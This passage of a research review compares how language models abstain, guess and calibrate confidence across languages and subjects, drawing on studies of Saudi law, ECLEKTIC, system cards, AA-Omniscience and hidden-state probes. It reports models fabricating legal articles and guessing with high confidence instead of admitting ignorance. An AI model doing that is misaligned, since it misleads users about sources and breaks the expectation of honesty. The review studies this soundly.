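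On yes-or-no questions, the models agreed with 19.2% of false premises and confirmed 57.7% of true ones. So they could often recognise a correct pairing of article and topic, but could seldom produce one. A model with such partial knowledge could honestly say that a rule is "probably around Article 20", but the test required a single number or an abstention.

### How far the legal result extends

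The study is good evidence that asking in English does not fix a model's ignorance of Saudi law, but much weaker evidence that language never matters.

Arabic has a lot of text online, and developers test their models in it. A model that handles Arabic and English equally well could still do much worse in Hausa, so the study does not rule out a gap in low-resource languages.

The sample is also small, because limits on free use cut the 720 responses Alrajeh planned to 372, including only 55 of 240 from Gemini. The questions were asked in random order, so the missing responses should not bias the results, but the estimates are less precise. If we treat the responses as independent, the data rule out an overall loss of accuracy in Arabic of more than about 10 percentage points. For fabrication on traps, the true rate in Arabic could be anywhere from about 16 points lower than in English to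 18 points higher. The sample is easily large enough to detect a gap of 50 points between laws, but it may be too small to detect a moderate gap in honesty between languages.

With only two laws, it is also hard to say why the Saudi one is difficult. It is less documented than the GDPR, but it is also newer, has changed since it was passed, and leaves many details to separate regulations. A model that learned the original text might give an answer that was once right. Comparing a dozen laws would help. If the amount of documentation explains the difficulty, models should also do badly on the data-protection law of a small English-speaking country such as Barbados, and well on a much-discussed Arabic statute such as Egypt's civil code.

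The comparison of languages combines both laws, which could hide an effect. The official text of the Saudi law is in Arabic, so a model might remember it slightly better when asked in Arabic, and remember the GDPR slightly better when asked in English. These two effects would cancel out in the average. The effect can't be large for the GDPR, because direct retrieval was nearly perfect in both languages, but it could be larger for the Saudi law.

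Only one researcher checked the correct answers. None of the models tested was among the strongest available, and the strongest models may know the Saudi law better or may admit more readily that they don't.

### Facts from a single language

The GDPR is a poor test of whether knowledge carries over between languages, because people discuss it in so many that a model can learn its contents separately in Arabic and English. *ECLEKTIC* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tests models on facts that are well documented in only one language. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. The German Wikipedia had an article on the voice actor, Tobias Meister, but the other 11 Wikipedias that the researchers checked did not.

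For each of 12 languages, the researchers looked for Wikipedia articles with at least 100 views in 2023 and no equivalent in the other 11 languages. A language model wrote a question from the opening sentences of each article. Human annotators then removed questions about general knowledge and added any context that a foreign reader would need. A question about the television series "Survivor", for instance, had to specify the Israeli version. The remaining 384 questions were translated into the other 11 languages, and a second group of annotators corrected the translations. This gave 4,608 questions.

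Goldman and colleagues report two scores. Overall success is the share of questions that a model answers correctly both in the language tested and in the fact's original language. The transfer score counts only facts that the model knows in the original language, and gives the share that it can also produce in the language tested. Therefore

overall success = share known in the original language × transfer score

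Gemini 2.0 Pro had an overall success of 41.6% and a transfer score of 65.0%, so it knew 41.6/65.0 = 64% of the facts in their original language. The same calculation for other models divides their failures into two parts:

| Out of 100 questions | Correct in both languages | Known in the original language only | Not known in the original language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 42 | 22 | 36 |
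| GPT-4o | 39 | 19 | 42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34 | 22 | 43 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 2 | 8 | 91 |

(Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.)

The third column shows the effect of language, since only the language of the question changes. The last column mostly shows the effect of the subject. For the three large models, obscure subjects account for about two-thirds of the failures and language for about one-third. The loss due to language may be about two points larger than shown, because the averages appear to include each question in its original language, where transfer succeeds by definition.

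This helps explain why Alrajeh found so little effect of language. Switching languages causes a loss only when a model has learned a fact in one language and has to use it in another. The models had probably learned about the GDPR in both Arabic and English, and had learned very little about the Saudi law in either, so changing the language could make little difference. In a low-resource language, a model would have to draw nearly all its knowledge from other languages, including famous facts.

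Facts generally transferred much better between languages that share a script, and the amount of text in each language did not fully explain the loss. Gemini 2.0 Pro gave correct answers in Indonesian for every fact it got right in German, but in Japanese for only 23.5% of the facts it got right in Portuguese. Japanese has far more text online than Indonesian, but Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet, as German and Portuguese do. Most language pairs had only 16 to 64 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern covers many pairs and agrees with earlier research.

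Poor understanding of the questions was not the main problem. When Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the original passage, still in its original language, it answered 94.3% of questions correctly in both languages, compared with 34.5% from memory. Smaller hints helped less:

| What Gemini 2.0 Flash received | Overall success |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 34.5% |
| Advice to use its knowledge in other languages | 35.3% |
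| The name of the original language | 41.4% |
| The title of the original Wikipedia article | 47.4% |
| The original passage | 94.3% |

The title does not always contain the answer, but it gives the model the subject's name as written in the original language. The improvement suggests that the model had stored some facts it could not retrieve when given the translated question. In such a case, an answer of "I don't know" accurately reflects what the model can retrieve, even though it has stored the fact.

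Larger models knew more facts but were not much better at transferring them between languages. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, then gained only about 7 points from a further fivefold increase in size. The problem also affected popular subjects. In a second version of the test, based on the most-viewed articles, Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 67.8%, only slightly higher than in the main test.

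The method assumes that a fact missing from a language's Wikipedia is also rare in the rest of that language's web. When that is wrong, a model may have learned the fact directly in that language, and the test will overstate how well the model transfers knowledge. This risk is growing because the selection of articles dates from July 2023, and newer models may have read translations written since then or the test itself, which is public.

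### How often Claude admits ignorance on these questions

Goldman and colleagues counted only correct answers, so their results do not show whether models guessed or abstained when they did not answer correctly. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has used the same questions to measure this. It grades each response as correct, incorrect or uncertain and reports the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so an abstention counts as zero and a wrong answer subtracts a point.

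The newest of these results are in the June 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety) for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 answered more of the multilingual questions correctly than any earlier Claude model. Its net score was statistically level with that of the previous best, Claude Mythos Preview, and both scored well above Claude Opus 4.8. Across the card's four factual tests (this one and three in English), Mythos 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by answering more questions correctly. Opus 4.8 had improved on its predecessors mainly by abstaining more, and it still gave the fewest wrong answers on three of the four tests.

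For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the full set of questions, including the translations. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of that system card, gives the rates from its charts as 12.1% incorrect and 55.2% unsure, which leaves 32.7% correct. The net score is then about 21, and the guess rate is 12.1/(12.1 + 55.2), or 18%. The same page gives figures for 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's internal set of difficult English questions, which allow a comparison:

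| Mythos Preview | Correct | Incorrect | Unsure | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100Q-Hard, English | 60.1% | 27.0% | 12.9% | 68% |
| Goldman and colleagues' questions, 12 languages | 32.7% | 12.1% | 55.2% | 18% |

If these figures are right, Mythos Preview answered far fewer questions correctly on the multilingual test but was much more likely to abstain when it didn't have the right answer. This is the opposite of what we would expect from English-centred training, and an example of scarcity leading to abstention. But the two tests differ in more than language. A question about a minor Korean television programme is obviously obscure, while a hard English question may concern a familiar subject and have a tempting wrong answer. The comparison also relies on one secondary source's reading of the charts.

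A low average can also hide differences between languages. If Mythos Preview missed the same number of questions in each language, and guessed on 12% of those in nine languages and 36% in the other three, its overall guess rate would still be 18%. So we can't tell from the published average whether Claude admits ignorance as readily in Hindi as in English. Even a breakdown by language would not cover low-resource languages, since the smallest of the 12 by number of speakers is Hebrew, which has a large Wikipedia.

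The earlier card for Claude Opus 4.6 is not comparable with these two because Anthropic used only questions in their original language, so the model never had to answer in one language using knowledge learned in another. Its results do suggest that extra reasoning can encourage guessing. Opus 4.6 gave the most correct answers at high effort, but its net score was slightly lower than with ordinary extended reasoning because it also gave more wrong answers.

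Some of Anthropic's later models have gone back to answering more often. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model's accuracy on the English questions of AA-Omniscience was 11 points higher than that of Opus 4.8, but its rate of wrong answers was also 6 points higher. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions, giving more correct and more incorrect answers. The successors to Mythos Preview may therefore be less cautious than it was on multilingual questions.

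Mythos Preview abstained often on obscure facts, while the models in Alrajeh's study made up articles of Saudi law. Training may explain the difference, since Anthropic trains Claude to decline when it isn't confident and the other developers may put less weight on this. The form of the answer may matter too. A statute has a short list of article numbers, so a guess always looks reasonable, whereas a model that has never heard of a German voice actor has no such list to choose from. The simplest way to find out would be to run the same model on both tests, but nobody appears to have published such results.

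### Places and the languages used there

Both tests use subjects tied to places, but places and languages don't match one to one. French is an official language of many African countries, so an obscure fact about Senegal may appear only in the French Wikipedia. In their test, Goldman and colleagues would count it as a French fact, along with facts about Paris. We therefore cannot use the results by language to judge models' knowledge of individual countries.

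India illustrates the difference. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, facts from the Hindi Wikipedia transferred well into other languages, with an average score of 78.6%, but transfer into Hindi averaged only 59.6%. This may be because people write a great deal about India in English. A fact missing from the English Wikipedia may still appear in an English-language Indian newspaper, where the model can learn it in the Latin alphabet. If so, a model may have learned a good deal about India and still be hard to use in Hindi. Conversely, if a country's local affairs are documented only in its own language, someone asking about them in English would get poor answers.

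The two problems need different remedies. If a model knows a subject but can't retrieve it in Hindi, the user can ask in English, and developers can work on transfer between languages. If the model never learned the subject, as seems largely true of the Saudi law, switching languages doesn't help, and the honest response in every language is to abstain.

### Crossing subject and language

The missing test would cross well-known and obscure subjects with high- and low-resource query languages. In its simplest form it has four groups of questions, such as well-known and obscure facts in English and the same facts in Hausa. Each explanation then leads to a different pattern of guess rates. The figures below are made up:

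| | Well-known, English | Well-known, Hausa | Obscure, English | Obscure, Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither affects honesty | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Only the subject matters | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Only the language matters | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| The two matter only in combination | 40% | 40% | 40% | 80% |

A study that compared only well-known facts in English with obscure facts in Hausa would find a gap in each of the last three rows, so its results could not show which row applied. The last row would matter most to users, because tests of language alone or subject alone would miss the problem facing someone who asks in Hausa about local history.

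The obscure facts should include some documented mainly in Hausa. Otherwise, the test could not show whether a model knows some things only in that language.

As the GDPR results suggest, a strong model can answer nearly every question about a famous subject in English, which leaves few failures for computing a guess rate. If it misses 5% of such questions, researchers need about 4,000 of them to find 200 misses. Trap questions take less effort, since researchers can ask about a clause that a famous treaty does not contain. But the prompt should then offer "there is no such clause" and "I don't know" as separate answers, so that a model that knows the treaty isn't counted as admitting ignorance.

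Comparisons of abstention across languages should also use the same missed questions, since a model asked in Hausa will miss many easier ones. Researchers could first require the model to answer every question in both languages, then compare abstention only on the questions it missed in both. Questions it missed only in Hausa would need a separate analysis, because the model has the knowledge but can't use it in Hausa.

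Detecting a combined effect of language and subject takes more data than detecting a difference between two groups. With guess rates near 50%, about 100 unanswerable questions per group give an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference. For the same chance of detecting a language gap that is 20 points wider for obscure subjects, a study needs about 200 questions for each of the four combinations of language and subject. Alrajeh collected 118 responses to traps from three models together, so even a much larger version of that study would be affordable.

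## Does confidence match accuracy equally well across languages and subjects?

Confidence usually matches accuracy better in English than in other languages, at least in the open models that researchers have tested. Some models are underconfident outside English, so a poor match doesn't always lead to fabrication. The usual measures of this match also depend on how much a model knows, so part of the language gap is a gap in knowledge. There is much less evidence about subjects, and the published results of the main test of leading models don't include guess rates by subject.

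### Eight model families

Zhou and colleagues tested eight models from different families, each with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on two human-translated sets of multiple-choice questions. MMMLU has exam questions in 15 languages, and Belebele has questions about short passages in 122 language variants. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen option.

The table shows the ECE on MMMLU. The last column leaves out languages in which the model scored below 25%, the rate expected from random guessing, because Zhou and colleagues advise against interpreting calibration in those cases.

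| | English | Other languages | Gap (points) | Gap without below-chance languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4.6% | 23.1% | 18.5 | 17.5 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1% | 26.2% | 17.1 | 10.2 |
| Mistral | 23.9% | 34.2% | 10.3 | 1.8 |
| Phi | 20.5% | 27.1% | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8% | 21.2% | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% | 1.6 | No figures by language |
| Olmo3 | 28.7% | 27.2% | −1.4 | No figures by language |

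Leaving out these languages removes 15 of the 84 non-English results for the first six models. Seven of the 15 are Mistral's, and without them its gap almost disappears. Mistral got only 0.1% of the Bengali questions right, which is too low for random guessing and suggests that it often failed to answer with one of the four letters. Llama 3's large gap hardly changes.

Olmo3 has no gap between English and other languages because it is about as badly calibrated in English as in the others. Qwen3's small gap is more encouraging. Its developers trained it on text in 119 languages, compared with 29 for Qwen2.5. The added languages may have narrowed the gap, but they also trained Qwen3 on twice as much text, which may have helped too.

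Llama 3's calibration differs between English and other languages, but among the other languages, resource level makes little difference. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) is 23.0% in the six lower-resource languages and 23.8% in the eight higher-resource ones. Script makes more difference, with an average of 18% in the eight languages that use the Latin alphabet and 31% in the six that don't. Similarly, facts transfer more easily between languages that share a script.

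Across Belebele's languages, Llama 3's confidence scores tend to be better in languages with more text online. The amount of text has a correlation of 0.66 with AUROC and −0.59 with the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. But both measures also tend to improve when a model knows more answers.

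### Underconfidence and overconfidence

Llama 3 and Aya have similar expected calibration errors outside English, but Llama 3 tends to be underconfident and Aya overconfident. Llama 3's average confidence outside English is 34.5%, while its accuracy is 41.2%. Across all languages, Aya's average confidence is about 77%, while its accuracy is about 49%. Aya is overconfident in English too.

If a developer made Llama 3 and Aya abstain whenever their confidence was below 50%, Llama 3 would withhold 79% of its correct answers outside English, compared with 26% in English. Aya would answer far more questions and get many of them wrong.

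Llama 3 is most underconfident in languages with plenty of text. Its accuracy exceeds its average confidence by 19 points in Japanese and 11 in Korean and German, but by less than 1 point in Swahili and Bengali. In Yoruba it is slightly overconfident on average.

The format of the answers may explain some of the underconfidence. If a model divides all its probability among four letters, the letter it chooses must have at least 25%. Llama 3's average confidence in Japanese was 24.0%, so some of the probability must have gone to other tokens, which isn't the same as doubt about the answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore tried two other scoring methods, one of which compares the full text of the options. English still had the best results on every measure.

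Llama 3 can be badly overconfident when it has to write its own answer. Zhou and colleagues gave it general knowledge questions in seven languages and maths problems in eight, and measured its confidence in four ways. Averaged over the four, its expected calibration error (ECE), the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, was 17.6% in English and 35.4% in the other languages on the knowledge questions. On the maths problems, it was 14.7% in English and 30.1% in the other languages.

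In one analysis of the maths problems, Llama 3 got 18% right in Bengali and had an ECE of 66%. Confidence can't fall below zero, so underconfidence can account for at most 18 points of that error, and overconfidence must account for at least 48. Asking for a reference is more like solving these problems than taking a multiple-choice test, so Llama 3's underconfidence on MMMLU is little protection against fabrication.

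Asking the model in English whether its proposed answer was correct, one of the four methods, nearly closed the gap between English and other languages on the maths problems. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 11.0% in English and 12.6% in other languages. Zhou and colleagues regard the small gap as a side effect of the English wording. The same method still left a gap of 12.5 points on the knowledge questions, so asking about confidence in English does not reliably close the gap.

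### Why ECE alone misleads

Llama 3's results on MMMLU show how a model can look well calibrated when it knows almost nothing:

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC | AUROC if it always knew when it was guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 58.8% | 4.6% | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Portuguese | 50.4% | 47.1% | 10.5% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Japanese | 43.0% | 24.0% | 28.4% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
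| Swahili | 32.2% | 31.5% | 23.8% | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Yoruba | 27.4% | 29.4% | 8.2% | 0.58 | 0.56 |

Llama 3 is better calibrated in Yoruba than in Portuguese as measured by expected calibration error (ECE), but its accuracy in Yoruba is barely above chance. A model that guessed at random with 25% confidence would have an ECE of about zero. The same pattern appears on Belebele, where Llama 3's ECE is 2% in Lao, with 33% accuracy, and 13% in German, with 87% accuracy.

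AUROC has a different problem. When a model guesses, no confidence score can separate the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. The last column of the table gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It imagines a model that knows a share k of the answers, guesses among four options on the rest, and always knows which it is doing. If its accuracy is A, then

A = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (4A − 1)/3

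A known answer always has higher confidence than a wrong one. A lucky guess has the same confidence as a wrong one, which counts as half. Therefore

AUROC = [k + (A − k)/2] / A = (A + k) / 2A

At Llama 3's accuracy in Swahili, even a model that always knew whether it knew the answer would have an AUROC of only 0.65. Llama 3 scores 0.61, so its poor score in Swahili mostly reflects how few answers it knows. In Japanese, it scores 0.62 against a possible 0.78, and lack of knowledge doesn't explain that gap. These comparisons are approximate because the calculation ignores partial knowledge, which real models have.

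Zhou and colleagues report an ECE of 42% for Llama 3 in Chinese, which looks wrong. The model's accuracy was 23.1%, and its average confidence was 22.2% on correct answers and 23.6% on wrong ones. Under the standard formula, these numbers can't produce an ECE that high, so either one of the figures is wrong or the ECE comes from different confidence scores. Leaving out Chinese lowers Llama 3's average ECE outside English only to about 22%. Still, the mismatch is a reason to trust the overall pattern more than the exact figures.

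### Better confidence from earlier layers

Zhou and colleagues showed that earlier layers give better-calibrated confidence outside English. They took the answer from the final layer as usual, then applied the model's output step to each earlier layer to see how much probability it gave to the same answer. In the 32-layer Llama 3, expected calibration error (ECE) in many languages was lowest from about layer 24 onwards, but rose again towards the final layer. At layer 29, ECE fell by more than 13 points in German and 16 in Hindi, but rose slightly in English.

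Their method, Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble (LACE), uses this pattern to produce a better confidence score:

1. Collect questions with known answers in each language.
2. Find the layers whose ECE in that language is lower than the final layer's.
3. For each new question, average the probabilities that those layers give to the model's answer.
4. Adjust the result with a curve, fitted separately for each language, that converts raw confidence into the accuracy observed at that level.

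The model's answers stay the same throughout. The table shows the results on new MMMLU questions, averaged over all 15 languages:

| | Llama 3: ECE | Llama 3: AUROC | Aya: ECE | Aya: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 22.4% | 0.64 | 24.4% | 0.68 |
| Best single layer for all languages | 14.3% | 0.71 | 17.6% | 0.67 |
| LACE without the curve | 6.0% | 0.73 | 11.4% | 0.68 |
| LACE with the curve | 3.1% | 0.69 | 3.5% | 0.67 |

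Llama 3's earlier layers are better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as their higher AUROC shows. This supports the idea that English-centred training distorts a signal the model already has. For Aya, LACE mostly corrects the scale of the confidence scores. Applying a single curve for all languages to Aya's final layer lowers its ECE to 9.2%. Zhou and colleagues did not test the final layer with a separate curve for each language, so it is unclear how much of LACE's further improvement comes from the choice of layers.

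The benefit was less consistent when Llama 3 wrote its own answers. Outside English, LACE cut the ECE from 38% to 19% on maths problems, but only from 26% to 21% on knowledge questions. In English, it made the ECE about 3 points worse on both.

LACE should be practical even in some languages with little text. With 500 labelled questions per language, it chose nearly the same layers as with 1,000, though with 100 the choice was much less stable. It also worked on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, lowering the ECE from 23.5% to 6.1% before the curve was applied. But LACE needs access to a model's inner layers, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. A developer would also have to make the model act on the better score, for example by abstaining when the score is low.

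### Confidence in words

Chatbot users usually see phrases such as "I'm fairly sure" rather than probabilities. The model has to choose these phrases well, and the reader has to understand them as intended. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) studied both steps in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi.

In a study of readers, GPT-5 mini wrote answers with different degrees of certainty in each language. Native speakers then estimated the lowest and highest chance of being right that the model seemed to assign to each answer. Averaged over all 80 answers per language, the range was 39% to 61% in English, 47% to 69% in Italian and 34% to 60% in Japanese. Italian and Hindi speakers gave relatively high ratings to the least certain phrases, and Japanese speakers gave relatively low ratings to the most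 certain ones.

If these differences are real, Italian readers may be reassured by a hedge that English readers would take as a warning. But the phrases were not translations of one another, so the Italian ones may have expressed more confidence. Each language had only 7 to 10 raters, and the researchers excluded anyone whose ratings of very certain or very uncertain phrases fell outside set limits. This removed three of the ten Hindi speakers and none of the English speakers. The researchers meant to exclude careless raters, but the rule could also remove people who really do read hedges differently.

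Speakers of the same language also disagree about how much confidence a phrase expresses. Raters split into groups whose ranges did not overlap for a quarter of the Japanese phrases and 14% of the English ones. One Japanese answer said roughly, "I really don't have confidence, but I'll go with B for now." Some raters took this to mean almost no confidence and others moderate doubt.

Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They compared four signs of confidence: the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer letter, agreement among ten sampled answers, a stated percentage, and a hedging phrase converted into a range of probabilities using the readers' ratings. The letter's probability matched accuracy best and the stated percentage worst. This may help explain why the models that fabricated articles of Saudi law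 could state such high confidence in them.

English had the lowest average ECE, though its advantage over French was not statistically significant. Differences in accuracy explained part of the gap between languages, but language still had an effect after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, especially when models expressed their confidence in hedges without first seeing examples. This is good evidence that differences in knowledge don't fully explain the gap. All seven languages have plenty of text, however, so the study can't show whether hedges become less reliable in a language with less text, such as Hausa.

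When five of the models had to write their own answers, their hedges were barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56). About 25% of the answers were right, and the ECE was 49%. The average probability of the words in an answer was no better a guide, with an AUROC of 0.55 and an ECE of 54%.

### Guess rates by subject

The AA-Omniscience test covers 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues had GPT-5 write the test's original 6,000 questions from authoritative sources and remove those that were too easy or ambiguous. In the prompt, they tell the model being tested that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

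The paper and Artificial Analysis's current site break down only the net score (right answers minus wrong ones) by domain, not the guess rate. The net score depends on both knowledge and caution, so models with very different guess rates can have the same score. For example, a model that gets 45% right and 45% wrong has a guess rate of 82%, while one that gets 10% right and 10% wrong, and abstains on the rest, has a guess rate of 11%, but both have a net score of zero.

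The net scores show that models have different strengths. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 led in business; and Grok 4 led in the other two domains. Grok 4 Fast ranked seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. These results could reflect differences in knowledge, caution or both.

*HalluHard* (2026) asked models short questions about the arts, geography, history, research and science, and found that hallucination did not seem to depend on the domain. The kind of question mattered more. In the arts and research, models were more likely to abstain on invented items than on obscure real ones. A model that correctly says it has never heard of an invented painter may therefore still make up facts about a little-known real one.

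Guess rates differ widely between models. Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Argon a guess rate of 4% on the current version of AA-Omniscience, and in November 2026 it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. Both models were asked the same questions and were invited to abstain in the same way.

Greater knowledge doesn't explain this spread. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a guess rate of only 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67, so it answers about 12% of questions incorrectly. That is 12 of the 21 percentage points it didn't get right, for a guess rate of about 57%, close to that of GPT-6.2 Astra.

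Jackson and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025. Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered 39% of the questions correctly, but Grok 4's guess rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly and had a guess rate of 26%.

A model can also become more cautious without becoming much more accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's guess rate was 51%, down from 92% for OpenAI's previous model, while accuracy rose only modestly.

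These results support part of the explanation from incentives, because models facing the same test can vary greatly in how readily they guess. What developers reward in training is a likely cause, but they don't publish enough about their training to confirm it, and models also differ in size, data and reasoning settings. Every question is in English, so the results also don't show whether a cautious model remains cautious in other languages.

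The net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, so a model can expect to gain by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident. Even a perfectly calibrated model following that rule would give some wrong answers and have a guess rate above zero. Fable 5.2's 57% guess rate is therefore compatible with a high net score, but a user who needs a real court case may want a higher confidence threshold.

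Even if Artificial Analysis published guess rates by domain, readers could learn little from them about how thin documentation affects guessing. The company chose the domains for their economic importance and did not rank them by how much people have written about them. Law includes both famous constitutional cases and obscure regulations, and software engineering includes both popular and neglected programming tools. Researchers could instead estimate how often each fact appears in a large web archive and compare guess rates on common and rare facts within each domain.

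### What a fair comparison would hold constant

Knowledge is the most important thing to hold constant. *KGHaluBench* (2026) shows why with two models whose answers matched the reference descriptions equally often:

| | Matched the reference | Hallucinated | Abstained | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% | 96% |

The two models know about the same amount by this measure, so a difference in knowledge can't explain the difference in their guess rates. A comparison of languages or subjects also needs to control for knowledge. Llama 3 gets 32% of MMMLU questions right in Swahili, so researchers could compare its confidence on those questions with its confidence on English questions hard enough to give the same accuracy. Harder questions may differ in kind, so researchers should also compare translations of the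 same questions. If confidence matched accuracy better in English in both comparisons, neither greater knowledge nor the choice of questions would be a likely explanation.

Researchers should also measure confidence the same way in every language. The probability a model gives an answer letter in English is not comparable to a verbal hedge in Hindi, and readers of each language need to judge the hedges in it. Researchers should report whether a model is overconfident or underconfident along with its ECE and AUROC, and use the same number of answers in each language.

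Measures of calibration need to treat abstentions separately from answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), 14 models were told to report zero confidence whenever they gave no answer, but they did so after only 7% to 80% of abstentions, depending on the model. Two models mostly reported values such as 95% to 98%, which plausibly meant that they were confident in the decision to abstain. Counting those values as confidence in an answer would make a cautious model look badly calibrated, so the paper calculates calibration only on actual answers.

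Calibration scores are hard to compare when a model abstains more in one language than another. Suppose it answers 900 of 1,000 questions in English with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 10%, and 300 of the same questions in Hausa with an ECE of 5%. It looks better calibrated in Hausa, but those 300 are probably the questions it found easiest. Researchers could avoid this problem by first requiring an answer and a confidence score for all 1,000 questions, then allowing abstention in a second round.

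## Does a model register its own ignorance in every language?

In every language researchers have tested, including Khmer, Lao and Amharic, a model's internal activity carries some information about which questions are unanswerable or which answers are wrong. This information is harder to detect in some languages than in others, and a model can have it and still give a false answer. Nearly all the evidence that models act on this information comes from English.

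The remedy depends on whether a model that fabricates a source in Lao has some usable sign of its ignorance. If it does, developers might fix the problem with little effort by connecting that sign to the model's answers. Otherwise, they must first create one, because a model trained to say "I don't know" in Lao would have nothing to determine when it should.

### How researchers look for a sign

For every token, each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. To find out whether these numbers contain information about ignorance, researchers train a probe:

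1. They collect two kinds of question, such as answerable and unanswerable ones, and run them through the model.
2. They record the hidden state at one layer, usually at the last token of the question.
3. They fit a simple classifier that tells the two kinds apart.
4. They test the classifier on new questions in the same language, then in another language without refitting it.

A common choice of classifier gives each number in the hidden state a weight and turns the total into a probability:

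p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w the weights and b a constant that sets the cut-off. Because the classifier is simple, a good score suggests that the information is easy to read from the hidden state. If a probe trained in English also works in Lao, the model probably represents that information similarly in both languages.

The meaning of a probe's score depends on the questions used in step 1. Some researchers use questions that nobody could answer, such as those based on a false assumption or about a person who doesn't exist. Others use questions that the model has answered correctly or incorrectly. This is closer to the problem of fabricated sources, since most facts that a model doesn't know are about real things.

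### False premises in eight languages

Xiao, Chan and colleagues at Alibaba's DAMO Academy took the first approach in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025). They paired questions with a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?", with versions with a true premise, such as "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" They then translated the pairs from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao. Random guessing would classify about half of the questions correctly.

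Probes of the middle and upper-middle layers transferred best between languages. These are roughly the layers where Zhou and colleagues found better-calibrated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best layer was the 19th of 28. Even at that layer, a probe trained on English was 89% accurate in English but 79% in Khmer. Probes trained on any other language did worst on Khmer, while a probe trained on Khmer did about equally well in all eight languages.

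Much of the difference between languages is a simple shift in the probe's scores. Suppose a probe gives sound English questions an average score of 2 and flawed ones 6, with a cut-off of 4. If the averages in Lao are 5 and 9, the probe will classify nearly every Lao question as flawed, although the two kinds are just as far apart as in English. The overall average is 4 in English and 7 in Lao, so subtracting 3 from each Lao score brings the Lao averages into line with the English ones.

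Xiao and colleagues applied this correction to whole hidden states. In a test with English, Thai and Chinese, it raised average accuracy from 53% to 76% at the fourth layer. At the 18th layer, where there was little difference between the languages left to remove, accuracy rose only from 86.0% to 86.5%.

A more flexible mapping, which can also rotate and stretch the hidden states, closed most of the remaining gap. Xiao and colleagues fitted it on a few hundred translated questions. The best results for Qwen2.5-14B came from mapping each language onto a better-resourced one and using that language's probe:

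| Language of the question | Language of the probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Thai | Chinese | 88.3% |
| Malay | Chinese | 88.6% |
| Khmer | Malay | 88.2% |
| Lao | Thai | 86.6% |

These figures come from the best of many combinations of layers and probes, so they are probably slightly too high. They still suggest that the model distinguishes sound from flawed questions nearly as well in Lao as in Thai.

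Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned models (trained them further for a short time) to translate questions between languages. The training included no answers and did not indicate which questions were answerable. After training on Khmer–English pairs, probes on Qwen2.5-7B gained 2.3 points at the best layer, reaching an average of 88% across languages. In the upper layers of Llama-3.1-8B, probes gained more than 10 points after training on Khmer–Thai or Lao–English pairs. These tests measured only the probes, so they don't show whether the fine-tuned models admitted ignorance more often.

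On a second set of questions, about invented people, places and works, probes were 93% to 97% accurate even before fine-tuning. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, in most of the test set, GPT-4o wrote the unanswerable questions while the answerable ones came from older collections. A probe could therefore score well by recognising GPT-4o's style.

### A sign the model doesn't fully use

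Xiao and colleagues also tested what models write when they face a false premise, with and without a hint that the question might contain one. The table shows the share of false-premise questions that each model handled correctly:

| | English | Vietnamese | Khmer | Lao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no hint | 30.6% | 19.7% | 8.2% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with hint | 41.5% | 44.2% | 11.6% | 2.0% |
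| Qwen2.5-72B, no hint | 58.5% | 61.9% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, with hint | 72.1% | 68.0% | 44.9% | 38.1% |

They conclude that the models have information about false premises but don't fully use it. The hint may also have made the models suspicious of every question, and a test in which every question has a false premise can't reveal that.

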